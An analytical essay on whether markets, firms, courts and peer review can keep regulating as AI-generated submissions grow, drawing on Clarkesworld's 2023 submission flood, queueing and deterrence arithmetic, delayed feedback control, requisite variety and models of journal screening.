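# Can markets, firms, courts and peer review regulate AI-generated activity at scale?

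## How markets, firms, courts and peer review regulate through feedback

Markets, firms, courts and scientific journals steer conduct by responding to it. A seller whose product nobody wants loses money, a department that overspends gets a smaller budget, a litigant with a bad claim loses the case, and a scientist's weak paper is rejected. People built these arrangements when making a product, bringing a lawsuit or writing a paper took real effort, and AI has reduced the effort needed for all three.

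AI-generated activity means submissions, transactions, claims, code or other acts that AI wholly or mostly produces, whether or not a person sends them. Some of it comes from AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as buying, filing or coding with little human direction. An institution performs a regulatory function to the extent that it can tell acceptable from unacceptable conduct and change conduct by responding in time. It is still unclear how much of this function institutions can perform when AI-generated activity arrives in bulk.

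Clarkesworld, a small science fiction magazine, met the problem early. It takes stories from anyone, at any time of year, and pays 12 cents a word. It typically received about 1,100 submissions a month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). Before October 2022 its editor, Neil Clarke, banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or machine-written work. Fast Company Middle East (2023) put the number at 50 in December, just after the release of ChatGPT, and just under 120 in January. Clarke's *A Concerning Trend* (2023) reported that by the middle of February, 38% of the month's submissions had ended in bans. On 20 February more than 50 submissions came in before noon, and Clarke stopped accepting stories. He said in NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023) that the magazine had by then received 700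 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, and was on course for double its normal total.

Seven hundred stories in twenty days is close to the magazine's usual pace, so human writers were sending about as much as ever and machines accounted for nearly all of the excess. Clarke could still recognise most of the machine-written stories by their very poor writing and obvious patterns. Rejecting them and banning their senders was simple, though Clarke had no doubt that some had slipped past. Commercial detectors were no help, because they made mistakes in both directions and cost more than short fiction magazines could afford. Readers ran out of time, and the bans did not slow submissions. Each ban removed only one sender, and websites and online channels were advertising quick money from ChatGPT, with lists of magazines to try, so there was presumably always another.

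### The parts of a feedback loop

Clarke was running what legal scholars would describe as a system of control. Scott, in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, takes the definition from Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin: any such system has a standard or goal, monitoring that compares events with the standard, and action that tries to bring the two back into line. Splitting the monitoring into observation and comparison is useful because AI affects them differently. An editor can receive a story with almost no effort, but deciding whether a person wrote it, and whether it is any good, takes a reader's time. That time is a verification cost, meaning the time or money needed to establish whether a piece of work or a claim is sound.

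A feedback loop is a cycle in which an institution observes behaviour, compares it with a standard, and returns a consequence that changes later behaviour. Once volume grows, the delay between conduct and consequence also matters, and the consequence has to fall on someone who can act differently next time. At Clarkesworld, readers judged submissions against the standard of good fiction by human authors, and the consequence was payment, rejection or a ban. The delay grew as unread stories piled up, and others quickly replaced the people who were banned.

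Different organisations can set rules, monitor compliance and enforce the rules. Scott notes that in most developed countries legislatures write the rules, departments and specialist agencies monitor, and only courts can impose formal sanctions. The United States is unusual in how often it gives all of these jobs to a single agency. Scott also cites research showing that such regimes had gaps long before AI. Monitoring was incomplete, officials and firms read the same rule differently, and enforcers often negotiated where the law allowed them to punish. Regulation with these gaps is the fair baseline for judging what AI has changed.

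### Four institutions compared

| Institution | Standard | Observation and comparison | Consequence | Usual delay | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | What buyers will pay, set against cost | Buyers compare offers; sellers watch prices and sales | Profit or loss | Seconds to months | Owners of the business |
| Firm | Managers' goals and budgets | Managers read reports and accounts | Orders, money, promotion, dismissal | Days to a budget year | Employees and departments |
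| Court | Statute and precedent | Judges or juries weigh the parties' evidence | Ruling, penalty, new precedent | Months to years | The losing party, then others in a like position |
| Peer review | A field's idea of sound and new work | Referees read the manuscript | Acceptance, revision or rejection | Weeks to many months | The authors |

The classic account of how markets handle information is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945). Hayek argued that the economic problem was how to use knowledge scattered among many people, such as which machine stands idle or which ship has an empty hold. In his example, tin becomes scarcer because a new use for it appears or a source of supply fails. The few people who know why bid for tin or switch to something else, the price moves, and users of tin everywhere economise without learning the cause. The adjustment then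 spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those, and to the things people make from all of them. Hayek compared producers watching prices to engineers watching a few dials.

The price mechanism takes little effort to run because it leaves out so much information. Tin users need to know only how scarce tin has become. Hayek conceded that the adjustments are never perfect and that prices work less well as they become more rigid, although other contract terms can then make some of the adjustments. The mechanism also depends on buyers being able to recognise what they are buying, as everybody can with tin. If buyers cannot easily tell a sound product from an unsound one, its price will reflect their guesses about quality, and a seller's profit will be weaker evidence that the product is good.

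The economist Ronald Coase asked why anyone gives orders if prices coordinate so well. A workman who moves from one department to another does so because somebody told him to, not because relative prices changed. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that using the market has costs, because people have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Economists call these transaction costs, which also include the costs of finding a partner, checking performance and enforcing the agreement. An employment contract reduces them by replacing many small bargains with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within stated limits. Some arguments for extending institutions to AI agents start from the prospect that transaction costs will fall.

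In Coase's account, a firm takes on more transactions until organising one more inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. Coase argued that internal costs rise because additional transactions become more expensive to organise and the person in charge makes more mistakes in allocating resources. If these costs never rose, one big firm could run all production. Management is thus a feedback loop with limited capacity, and this limit helps to determine the size of the firm.

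Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age*, distinguish managers, who can issue day-to-day orders and move staff or money at will, from regulators at arm's length, who have to set general rules, monitor compliance and try to correct departures. A firm swamped with machine-written code can therefore change its procedure the same day, at least in principle.

Judges have much less discretion. In the regimes that Scott describes, a court applies a sanction only when a monitoring body or some third party starts a case, so judges do not choose what they observe. They must also apply the law's own tests. A legislature may attach criminal penalties to a rule to reduce some conduct, but the court will still require proof of intent and of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and these protections often work against the legislature's aim. However, a ruling that becomes precedent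 guides people who were not involved in the case, and the expectation of a penalty can deter misconduct. A court can therefore regulate a great deal of conduct through few cases, provided that people believe misconduct would lead to a case.

Peer review relies on looser authority. Scott points out that community and competition can replace hierarchy in controlling behaviour, and journals use some of both. Referees are the authors' colleagues and usually work unpaid. Authors compete for journal space because jobs and grants depend on publication, so rejection has consequences for them. Editors can request reports from referees but cannot require them, so reviewing capacity grows only as fast as busy people's willingness to volunteer.

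### Lost information and political power

The political scientist Henry Farrell's article *AI as Governance*, reprinted in *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (2026), describes a system of governance as having an input of complex information, a technology that turns it into a simpler representation, and outputs that people use to coordinate. Prices summarise what producers know about production, bureaucratic categories summarise social facts, and votes and opinion surveys summarise what citizens want. Each summary is "lossy", meaning that it permanently discards detail. Farrell argues that large societies cannot do without these summaries, bad as they are. The same description fits the institutions in the table. A verdict reduces a dispute to liable or not liable, and an editor's decision reduces several years of laboratory work to accept or reject.

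Loss of information can make feedback fail even without overload. Farrell cites the argument that predictive policing can send more officers to districts with high arrest counts, where they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. Such a loop runs quickly and on schedule while its measurements reflect actual crime less and less. Farrell also cites research on Chinese surveillance, where citizens who expect punishment censor themselves and so hide what officials want to measure. Farrell discusses peer review only briefly. Language models are well suited to automating organisational duties such as personal statements and performance reviews, and Farrell conjectures that as their use spreads, peer review may degenerate, leaving worse knowledge and less trust.

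This account is part of a wider argument about what AI is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) objects to speculation that AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. The comparison with prices and files works well for models that summarise and classify, but it is less helpful for agents that buy things, file documents and write code, because their actions add to what institutions have to judge.

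Margaret Levi, also a political scientist, raises a sharper objection, about power, in the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*. She is responding to Dan Davies, who used cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, to explain how institutions escape accountability. Her counterexample is the Colorado River. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, the federal government gave settlers in the American Southwest plots sized for the wetter, more fertile Midwest. Most of the settlers failed, and wealthier farmers acquired the land. The compact of 1922 formalised the contest for water among the states, and powerful farmers and cities then pressed for dams. The authorities did not respond to scientific and popular feedback, even as the science improved and the harm grew. Levi argues that better information would have changed little because those with influence did not want a different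 result. She adds that managers receive conflicting feedback from different constituencies and need some way to decide between them.

Levi is right that a diagram of a feedback loop takes the standard as given and leaves out who chose it. This criticism applies less to Farrell, who asks how AI might redistribute political power and treats disputes over bias as fundamentally political. But it does limit what any study of response times and error rates can show, because a court that decides quickly, accurately and effectively may still be enforcing a rule that one side wrote for its own benefit.

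### Four ways activity can grow

AI-generated activity can grow in several ways, which strain different parts of the feedback loop. The simplest is growth in the number of items. Someone must observe each extra item and compare it with a standard, so the work of verification adds up, and delays follow if the number of readers, managers or judges stays fixed. The Clarkesworld case of February 2023 was almost entirely a problem of numbers.

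Growing variety makes it harder to apply the standard and make the comparison, because people wrote the rules with familiar cases in mind. Coase expected a firm's organising costs and mistakes to rise as its transactions became more dissimilar, even if their number stayed the same. More generally, under the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. The first machine-written stories submitted to Clarkesworld were fully generated and came from outside the United States. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) describes a quick shift towards partly generated stories, with the United States now the main source. A story that a person drafted and a model polished is harder to classify than a fully generated one.

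The speed of a feedback loop matters relative to how fast conduct changes. If senders change their methods every week and the institution responds once a year, its response applies to methods they have already abandoned. Coase makes a similar point when he remarks that organising costs rise with the probability of changes in the relevant prices. Clarke, who also wrote the magazine's submission software, compares the work to filtering email spam. The patterns shift, and the filter has needed regular changes for two years.

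Finally, the actors can become more alike. Thousands of people who use the same few models may make the same choices, and the same mistakes, at the same time. Hayek did not consider this, but his argument about tin depends on participants who know different things and whose fields of vision only partly overlap. If they all consult one source, the price aggregates less knowledge than the number of traders would suggest. Similarity can also help an institution, because uniform conduct is easy to spot. Machine-written stories were recognizable by their shared patterns. But as Clarke saw at the time, honest writers share some of those patterns, such as the region they write from, and a crude filter would exclude them too.

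### Three tests of a working loop

A strained institution has not failed if it still responds in time to make a difference, tells good from bad with tolerably few errors in both directions, and changes what people and machines do next. Records of waiting times are often enough to show whether it responds in time. Errors are harder to measure because somebody has to establish the truth independently. Changes in behaviour are the hardest to measure because this requires some idea of what people would have done without the institution's response.

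We cannot answer any of these questions by showing that workload has risen. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that journals on ScholarOne Manuscripts, a platform that publishers use to handle papers, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Together, these increases amount to growth of more than half in two years, a rate many editors would call unsustainable. Submissions could grow this much whether journals had found enough referees, were rejecting more papers without review, or had referees who had stopped reading carefully.

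Clarkesworld's record since it reopened in March 2023 is more mixed than its closure suggested. An automated check now sends suspicious stories to a separate queue, and Clarke reads all of them himself so that the other readers can continue their ordinary work. The magazine has since withstood much worse surges than the one that closed it. Human authors whom the check wrongly flags wait between a few hours and a couple of weeks longer, and Clarke has published some of the stories it flagged by mistake. The process seems to perform adequately on timeliness and wrongful rejection, but the evidence comes from the editor himself, and nobody can count the machine-assisted stories that passed unnoticed.

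The bans look weaker. The magazine has banned thousands of people, yet in 2025 it received 14,805 submissions, excluding those that led to bans, which was roughly 130 more a month than in 2024. Stories that Clarke suspected of AI assistance, but not strongly enough to ban the author, also rose by roughly 130 a month, which would account for the whole increase. The bans might have kept the number lower, but they have not stopped people from submitting such stories. Staying open to submissions now burdens Clarke, who does the extra checking alone, and authors working in other languages, because the time spent on AI disrupted the short submission windows the magazine had been holding for them.

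## What control, queueing and deterrence theory say about volume and speed

Clarkesworld relies on one man to read every story that its software flags. As the flow of flagged stories approaches the limit of what he can read, the wait for their writers grows much faster than the flow.

### Queues near capacity

In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random, one worker handles them in turn, and the time each takes varies at random around a steady average. Over the long run, the mean time from an item's arrival to its completion is

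T = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of items the worker could complete in a month without ever being idle. A worker who can complete 100 items a month and receives 80 takes a twentieth of a month on average to return each one, or about a day and a half. With 90 arrivals the average is three days, and with 99 it is a month. Arrivals have then grown by less than a quarter, while the delay is 20 times as long.

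The cause is that work arrives in bunches. A worker cannot use a quiet Monday to read what will arrive on Friday, so idle time is lost and busy spells leave a backlog. The backlog clears within days if there is capacity to spare, but with almost no spare capacity, the next bunch arrives before the last has cleared. Above 100 arrivals a month, the backlog has no long-run average, and at 110 it grows by ten a month for as long as the excess lasts.

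*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula that allows for any spread of task times. The wait before work starts is the product of three terms: the mean task time; a congestion factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use; and a variability factor (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of task times divided by the square of their mean. In the simple queue, c² is 1, and adding the mean task time to the wait gives the formula above.

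AI help can lengthen waits even when it reduces the average task time, because it can also make task times more variable. In the paper's example, a team needs an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation (c² of 0.10). If it checks an AI draft instead, and repairs the occasional bad one later, it needs 0.85 hours on average, with far more variation (c² of 1.25). When a task arrives every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, even though AI saves nine minutes a task. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because near capacity the time saved per task reduces waiting more than the extra variation increases it. A team that is already overloaded benefits only if review plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the task by hand, and only if it uses AI for enough of its tasks. With the same figures, a team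 receiving 1.1 tasks an hour would need to use AI for at least 61% of them.

All of this assumes that people work at a fixed rate, but people under pressure often check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is a rational response. A reviewer should examine a draft only if its apparent chance of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss that an hour of review causes to everything else in the queue, κ is how quickly review finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. Congestion raises θ, and therefore the threshold. In one of their calibrations, a rise in the share of risky drafts moves the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of error is no longer reviewed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, adds two human failings: people trust automated output too much, and repeated approval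 requests tire them until they approve by reflex.

Some evidence suggests that workload changes decisions as well as waiting times. In 2012, two of the six districts of Israel's magistrate's courts gained six senior registrars, for reasons unrelated to the judges' performance, and the civil caseload per judge fell substantially. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, found that this changed both the process and the outcomes of decisions. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, notes that the judges invested more resources in each case. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less often valid. Waiting times can therefore stay steady even when decision-makers are overloaded.

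Naito shows why hiring more reviewers may only delay overload. The load is the number of submissions multiplied by the review time each one needs. If it grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Capacity can keep up only if it also grows by 30% a year. But no flow grows that fast forever, and Naito describes the capacity constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. He also excludes fields where a mechanical check can establish correctness, since capacity there can grow with computing power. The calculation is a reasonable guide to the next few years in courts, patent offices and journals. After that, much depends on where demand stops growing, and delays may help to stop it.

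### Delay as a brake on demand

The legal scholar George Priest argued in 1989 that court congestion limits itself. Waiting makes a lawsuit less attractive, so as delays grow, some people settle or never sue, and the backlog stops growing. *Induced Litigation* (Guthrie and George, 2004) summarises his conclusion that backlogs reflect an equilibrium of delay and that reforms only briefly change the time to a decision.

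This example applies the queue formula to invented numbers. Suppose people would file 120 cases a month if decisions were instant, and 40 fewer for each month of expected delay. If a court can decide 100 cases a month, delay deters enough people that filings settle at about 98, with a delay of 16 days. If the court's capacity rises to 110, the delay falls to ten days, but filings rise to 107, so new cases absorb most of the added capacity.

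Guthrie and George compare expanding courts to building roads. In case studies of new roads, 1% more capacity led to between 0.5% and 1% more travel in the long run. Guthrie and George suggest that an expansion could even leave courts more congested than before, once people have adjusted to quicker justice. They concede that the road evidence is unclear, because governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow anyway.

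The evidence from courts suggests a weaker effect than Priest's. *Judicial Expenditures and Litigation Access*, a study of thousands of car injuries over 15 years, estimates that a 10% larger court budget raises litigation rates by 3%, which would leave most of the new money to shorten queues or improve decisions. *The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) tested Priest's hypothesis on a programme to reduce delay and found that the programme shortened the time to settlement and to verdict over the period of the data. Bielen, Peeters and colleagues (2018) found in *Backlogs and litigation rates*, a study of 36 European countries between 2006 and 2012, that larger backlogs per judge reduced litigation only in highly litigious countries with highly independent judges. Backlogs therefore seem to discourage litigation in some places, but a court cannot count on this effect.

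Cheap filing weakens it further in two ways. More people want to sue at any given delay, and each has less reason to mind the wait. In the invented court above, suppose demand at zero delay doubles from 120 to 240 cases a month. The court still decides just under 100 a month, but the delay settles at three and a half months instead of 16 days. If an extra month of waiting also deters only ten filers a month instead of 40, the queue still reaches an equilibrium, but with a delay of 14 months.

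People would mind delay less because they have less at stake. If a claimant expects a payout of $1,000 and discounts future money at 20% a year, a claim that costs $500 up front is worth filing only if the decision will come within about four years. If AI reduces the cost to $50, the claimant can tolerate a wait of 16 years. In a real example from Arbel, firms that buy up consumer debts rarely sue for less than $500, and often not for less than $1,000, because a lawsuit is too much trouble. He expects AI to bring in suits of this kind, along with sound claims from people who never realised they had one. Delay does not separate the two kinds of claim very well, because it is harder on a tenant who needs a deposit back this month than on a company that files by the thousand, and leaving software waiting costs nothing.

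Delay before judgment also does little to discourage extra activity within a case. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of self-represented litigants in American federal courts, found that the number of docket entries per court in the first 180 days of their cases was 158% higher in 2025 than the pre-AI average.

Naito proposes that anyone who exceeds an ordinary allowance of submissions should have to spend their own verified time waiting for each extra one. Naito prefers this to a fee because wealth differs between submitters by orders of magnitude, whereas everyone has the same number of hours. A fee large enough to matter to a rich company would exclude most individuals. The scheme depends on reliable proof of identity, and Naito accepts that it raises ethical problems, including unequal burdens and delayed access.

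### Deterrence with a fixed number of checks

An institution that cannot examine everything may still control conduct if people fear being among those it does examine. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Suppose an institution makes K random checks on N acts. Misconduct brings a gain g, and anyone caught pays a penalty F. The chance of a check is K/N, so misconduct does not pay as long as KF/N is at least g, which means

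N ≤ KF/g.

With 1,000 checks, a penalty of 100 and a gain of 8, the limit is 12,500 acts. At that volume the institution checks 8% of acts, so the expected penalty is 8, equal to the gain. At 25,000 acts it checks 4% and the expected penalty falls to 4, so people have an incentive to cheat even though the institution does as many checks as before and catches offenders at the same rate per check. This simple version assumes everyone has the same gain, so everyone starts to cheat at the same point. If gains vary, misconduct spreads gradually, starting with those who have the most to gain.

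Making production easier can also lower the limit. If an unsound paper brings its author a benefit of 10 and takes effort valued at 2, the net gain is 8. When AI removes the effort, the net gain rises to 10, and the limit falls to 10,000 acts while the number of acts is rising.

In theory, the easiest response is to raise F, since a harsher penalty needs no more inspectors. Doubling it to 200 doubles the limit to 25,000. This stops working when people cannot pay. If offenders have only 20 to lose, a penalty above 20 deters them no more than a penalty of 20, and the limit stays at 2,500 acts. Raising F also fails against people whom nobody can find. If the institution can trace only one sender in five, the expected penalty is a fifth of its nominal size, and the limit is again 2,500. Naito notes that people can create or borrow identities unless somebody verifies them. A banned offender then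 has to do little more than open a new account, which may partly explain why thousands of bans have not stopped the submissions to Clarkesworld.

Harsher penalties also fall on the innocent. If everyone behaves well and 5% of checks wrongly find someone guilty, a thousand checks will punish 50 innocent people. A tenfold penalty makes each of those mistakes ten times as harmful, so some honest people will stay away.

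Linking acts to the people behind them looks more promising. If someone sends 50 unsound items and the institution checks 4% of everything, the chance that it checks at least one of the 50 is 87%. A flat penalty of 100 is still too small, because the expected penalty is 87 and the total gain is 400. But if one discovery leads the institution to the other 49, and it applies the penalty to all 50, the expected penalty is over 4,000. Heavy users of AI would then be easier to deter than occasional ones, if they cannot split their work among many names.

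Becker's condition may overstate or understate deterrence if its assumptions fail. It assumes that people know roughly how likely they are to be caught and respond to those odds. It also assumes that checks are random, but real institutions look harder at suspicious cases and can catch more with the same effort. Most importantly, it assumes that K stays fixed. If software can perform a reliable check on every submission, such as confirming that a cited case exists, K grows with N and the volume limit disappears. The limit still applies to offences that only an expert with enough time can detect.

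### Correction that arrives late

Deterrence works through the expectation of a penalty, so it can act before one is imposed. Much regulation, however, has to wait for results and then adjust. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic rule of feedback control, in which the correction is proportional to the gap between the target and what the regulator measures. The paper's version leaves out delay, which can cause the same rule to make things worse.

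Let x(t) be how far conduct is from the standard at step t. The regulator sees a reading that is d steps old and removes a share k of it:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d).

With no delay and k = 0.5, a deviation of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1. If the readings are instead ten steps old and the deviation has stood at 10 for some time, the regulator keeps subtracting 5 because the old readings still show 10. After 11 steps the deviation is −45, and only then does the regulator get a reading that reflects its first correction. It goes on to overcorrect in the other direction, and each swing is larger than the last.

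By a standard result, deviations die away only if the correction strength k is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), where d is the delay in steps and the angle is in radians. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten. A regulator with old information therefore has to make smaller corrections, which leave misconduct in place for longer.

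The length of a step depends on how often the regulated people or machines change their behavior. Arbel compares judges to the operators of a thermostat, who see the caseload rise and respond with filing fees or stricter standards for complaints. Suppose such a response comes two years late. If litigants revise their methods once a year, the delay d is 2 steps and the court can safely correct up to 62% of the deviation at each step. If AI lets them revise every month, the same two-year delay is 24 steps and the limit falls to about 6%. A queue near capacity lengthens the delay, which includes the wait for a decision.

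For long delays, the formula means that the system is stable if the corrections made while waiting for news add up to less than about 1.6 times the deviation. Extra steps are therefore dangerous only if conduct responds to the regulator at each one. Litigants who change tactics every month but pay no more attention to the court than before will respond less per step, so the system stays as stable as it was. Fast actors are a danger when they also respond quickly to the institution's signals, as trading programs do to prices.

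The model is also very simple, with one variable, a fixed delay and a regulator that does not learn. Many institutions respond with a yes or no instead of a proportional correction. An official who tracks corrections that have not yet taken effect can hold off on adding more, and so can correct harder without overshooting. But this requires some idea of how people will respond, and the thermostat example shows how easily that idea can be wrong. In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court required complaints to contain more plausible detail, largely because of the cost of the disclosure stage that follows. According to research that Arbel cites, the change had little effect on filing except by people without lawyers.

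### Variety and number

According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of different responses a regulator has limits how far it can reduce the variety of outcomes. Suppose there are 64 kinds of disturbance, the regulator has eight responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a particular outcome for only one kind of disturbance, so at most eight kinds can share an outcome. The 64 kinds therefore lead to at least eight different outcomes, whichever responses the regulator chooses.

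Wang and colleagues state the law using variety, V, which they define as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. The variety of the outcome is at least V(E) − V(R), where E is the environment and R is the regulator. In base 2, 64 disturbances have a variety of 6 and eight responses have a variety of 3, so the outcome has a variety of at least 3, which corresponds to eight possible outcomes.

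An obvious objection to applying this law to AI-generated volume is that it concerns the variety of disturbances, not their number. Ten thousand identical filings are one kind of disturbance, and a court may need only one response, such as a test-case ruling that it applies to the rest. Ten filings that each raise a new question of law could be harder. An equally important limit is the proof's assumption that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. A spam filter has only two responses, deliver and delete, but it can handle millions of different junk messages because deleting any of them leads to the same acceptable outcome. A regulator can therefore have far less variety than its environment when one response suits many disturbances.

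Institutions arrange for this on purpose. A standard form sorts thousands of different problems into a few categories, so a clerk who can accept the form, return it or refer it to a judge can process nearly all of them. The form loses detail, as Farrell describes. AI may undo some of this simplification. Naito points out that someone reading a thermometer knows in advance that the result is a temperature, whereas someone reading a model's output has to work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion before knowing what standard to apply. AI can also reword the same complaint 10,000 times. The court still needs only one response, but a person or system has to establish that the complaints are the same. The queue formula describes this verification work better than Ashby's law does.

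Ashby and Roger Conant later proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, a result called the good regulator theorem. The proof establishes less than this wording suggests. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) explains that the model is a partition, which sorts situations so that any two that call for different responses fall into different groups. A regulator need not understand why the situations differ, and it can ignore every difference that does not affect what it should do.

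Several recent papers apply these results to AI agents, and some withstand the objection about number better than others. Wang and colleagues require an agent's possible actions and internal states each to have at least as much variety as its environment. Almost nothing could meet this condition if it were taken literally. A thermostat with two settings keeps a room comfortable although the weather has endless states, because the occupants only need the temperature to stay within a range. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that agents work within a compressed set of distinctions relevant to the task. The law then applies to the compressed set, and the main difficulty is deciding which distinctions to include.

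*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control, and includes in it physical power, reaction time and how often a system can intervene. All three limit oversight, but a regulator that has the right response and too little time to use it has a problem of capacity or delay, which more kinds of response would not solve. The broader definition is more useful as a checklist, but the arithmetic of the original law no longer applies to it.

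Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an occasional audit is the wrong kind of regulator for a fleet of AI agents, because it acts once while the agents keep generating new behaviour. He calls this an application, not a proof, and he is right to be cautious, because an annual audit can produce one rule that covers a million similar acts. The problem with such an audit is mostly that it comes late.

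Janssen's narrower argument is much stronger. Suppose one agent is allowed to read confidential papers about a planned deal, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk in the same company. The offence would be for information to pass from the first agent to the second, but a log that records only permitted actions looks the same whether or not this happened. The two cases call for different responses, so an overseer who relies on that log cannot respond correctly to both. Janssen also notes that the good regulator theorem covers only overseers who can affect what happens next, so it does not apply to an auditor who only reports on the past. He has designed an experiment with expert panels to test his criterion but has not yet reported any results.

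Kumar and colleagues tested language models that judge the output of other models, varying whether the judge saw the material the output was supposed to respect, such as a source article. On one collection of texts, where guessing would score 0.5, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but the more expensive ones could not make up for the missing source. The partition argument implies this result, because even a highly skilled judge cannot recover a distinction that is missing from its input.

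The theory was much worse at predicting quantities. Of the 83 testable claims written down before the experiments, 81 were tested. The results went in the predicted direction for 50 of these and met the standard set in advance for only 32. Most of the numerical predictions drawn from the theory failed. One measured result also supports the objection about number. A judge that saw only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many real errors as one that saw all of it, so most of the variety in the source did not affect which errors the judge could find.

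## Economic models of screening when submissions become cheap

An institution can make worse decisions once weak work becomes easy to produce, even if it has time to check everything it receives. This is partly because the effort behind a piece of work used to be evidence about its author.

### Costly signals and diluted acceptances

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers could learn something from a degree even if it taught nothing useful. If able people find a degree easier to earn, some level of education may be worth the effort only for them. Economists call this a costly signal, an observable act that reveals quality because it is harder for weak candidates than for strong ones. Journals rely on such signals when they screen, which means sorting submissions of unknown quality by what they can observe.

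Suppose acceptance is worth 100 to any author, and a journal expects a long series of extra tests for every result. The tests take effort equivalent to 40 for a strong researcher and 120 for a weak one, so only the strong researcher runs them. If AI halves the effort for both, the weak researcher spends 60 to gain 100, so both run the tests and the journal can no longer use them to tell the two apart. The journal can restore the original effort levels by asking for twice as many tests, but then its reviewers have twice as much to read. If AI makes the tests equally easy for both researchers, no number of tests will separate them.

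When weak submissions increase, a larger share of the papers a journal publishes will be weak, even if reviewers judge each one as well as before. Suppose a journal receives 100 good papers and 100 weak ones, and accepts 80% of the good and 10% of the weak. It publishes 80 good papers and 10 weak ones, so 89% of what it publishes is good. If weak submissions rise to 1,000, the journal accepts 100 of them at the same rate, and the good share falls to 44%. To get back to 89%, it would have to cut its false positive rate, the share of weak papers it accepts, from 10% to 1%.

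A second round of review could nearly achieve this. If another reviewer makes mistakes at the same rates but independently of the first, and a paper has to pass both rounds, 64 good papers and 10 weak ones get through, so 86% are good. The second reviewer sees only the 180 papers that passed the first round, so the extra work is modest, although the journal loses 16 more good papers. But if exactly the same things mislead both reviewers, the same 180 papers pass the second round.

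This arithmetic assumes a fixed set of submissions. But authors decide what to submit partly by guessing how reviewers will judge it, so changes in reviewing also change what gets submitted.

### The spiral of submissions and accuracy

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a field with one elite journal and one large journal that publishes everything else. The elite journal has room for a fixed share of the field's papers. Each author has a rough idea of how good their paper is, and reviewers give it a score that is also imprecise. Submitting costs the author c, which includes the delay in publishing elsewhere, and acceptance brings a reward v.

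Two conditions determine the outcome. Authors submit if their chance of acceptance is at least c/v, the cost of a submission divided by the prize, and the journal sets its required score to fill its places exactly. Authors with weak papers mostly don't submit, which does part of the journal's sorting for it. Only the ratio c/v matters, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the prize.

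In the paper's first illustration, the journal has room for 20% of papers, and acceptance is worth five times the cost of submitting. Authors' and reviewers' errors in judging quality are each as large as the real spread in quality. With these settings, the two conditions are met when about 55% of authors submit. The average published paper is then 76% as far above the field's mean as the average paper in the best 20%. If the cost of submitting halves, 74% of authors submit, but the quality figure falls only to 73%, because the journal raises its required score as more papers arrive. If the extra load also doubles the size of reviewers' errors, 90% submit and the quality figure falls to 48%. At these settings, cheaper submission does little harm to readers unless it makes reviewing less accurate.

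Bergstrom and Gross explain how a rise in submissions can lead to still more submissions. Editors prefer their most accurate reviewers. When submissions rise, editors must either give those reviewers more work or turn to less accurate ones, and both make the scores noisier. Noisier scores improve the chances of weak papers, so more authors submit them, and the load rises again. The load settles at a higher level, and accuracy at a lower one, than the first rise in submissions alone would have produced. A temporary surge also takes longer to fade, because the inaccurate reviews it causes keep attracting submissions after it ends.

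Having more journals increases the reviewing work, because rejected authors can try again elsewhere, where editors don't know the paper's history. In an extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and never run out of journals. Only the best 20% then submit, and they keep trying until a journal accepts them. Reviewers add no information, and rejection only serves to make submitting too costly for everyone else. If c is the cost of submitting and v is the value of publication, the weakest author who still submits has a c/v chance of acceptance at each journal, so publication takes v/c attempts on average. That is five attempts if submitting costs a fifth of the value of publication, and 100 if AI reduces the cost to a hundredth.

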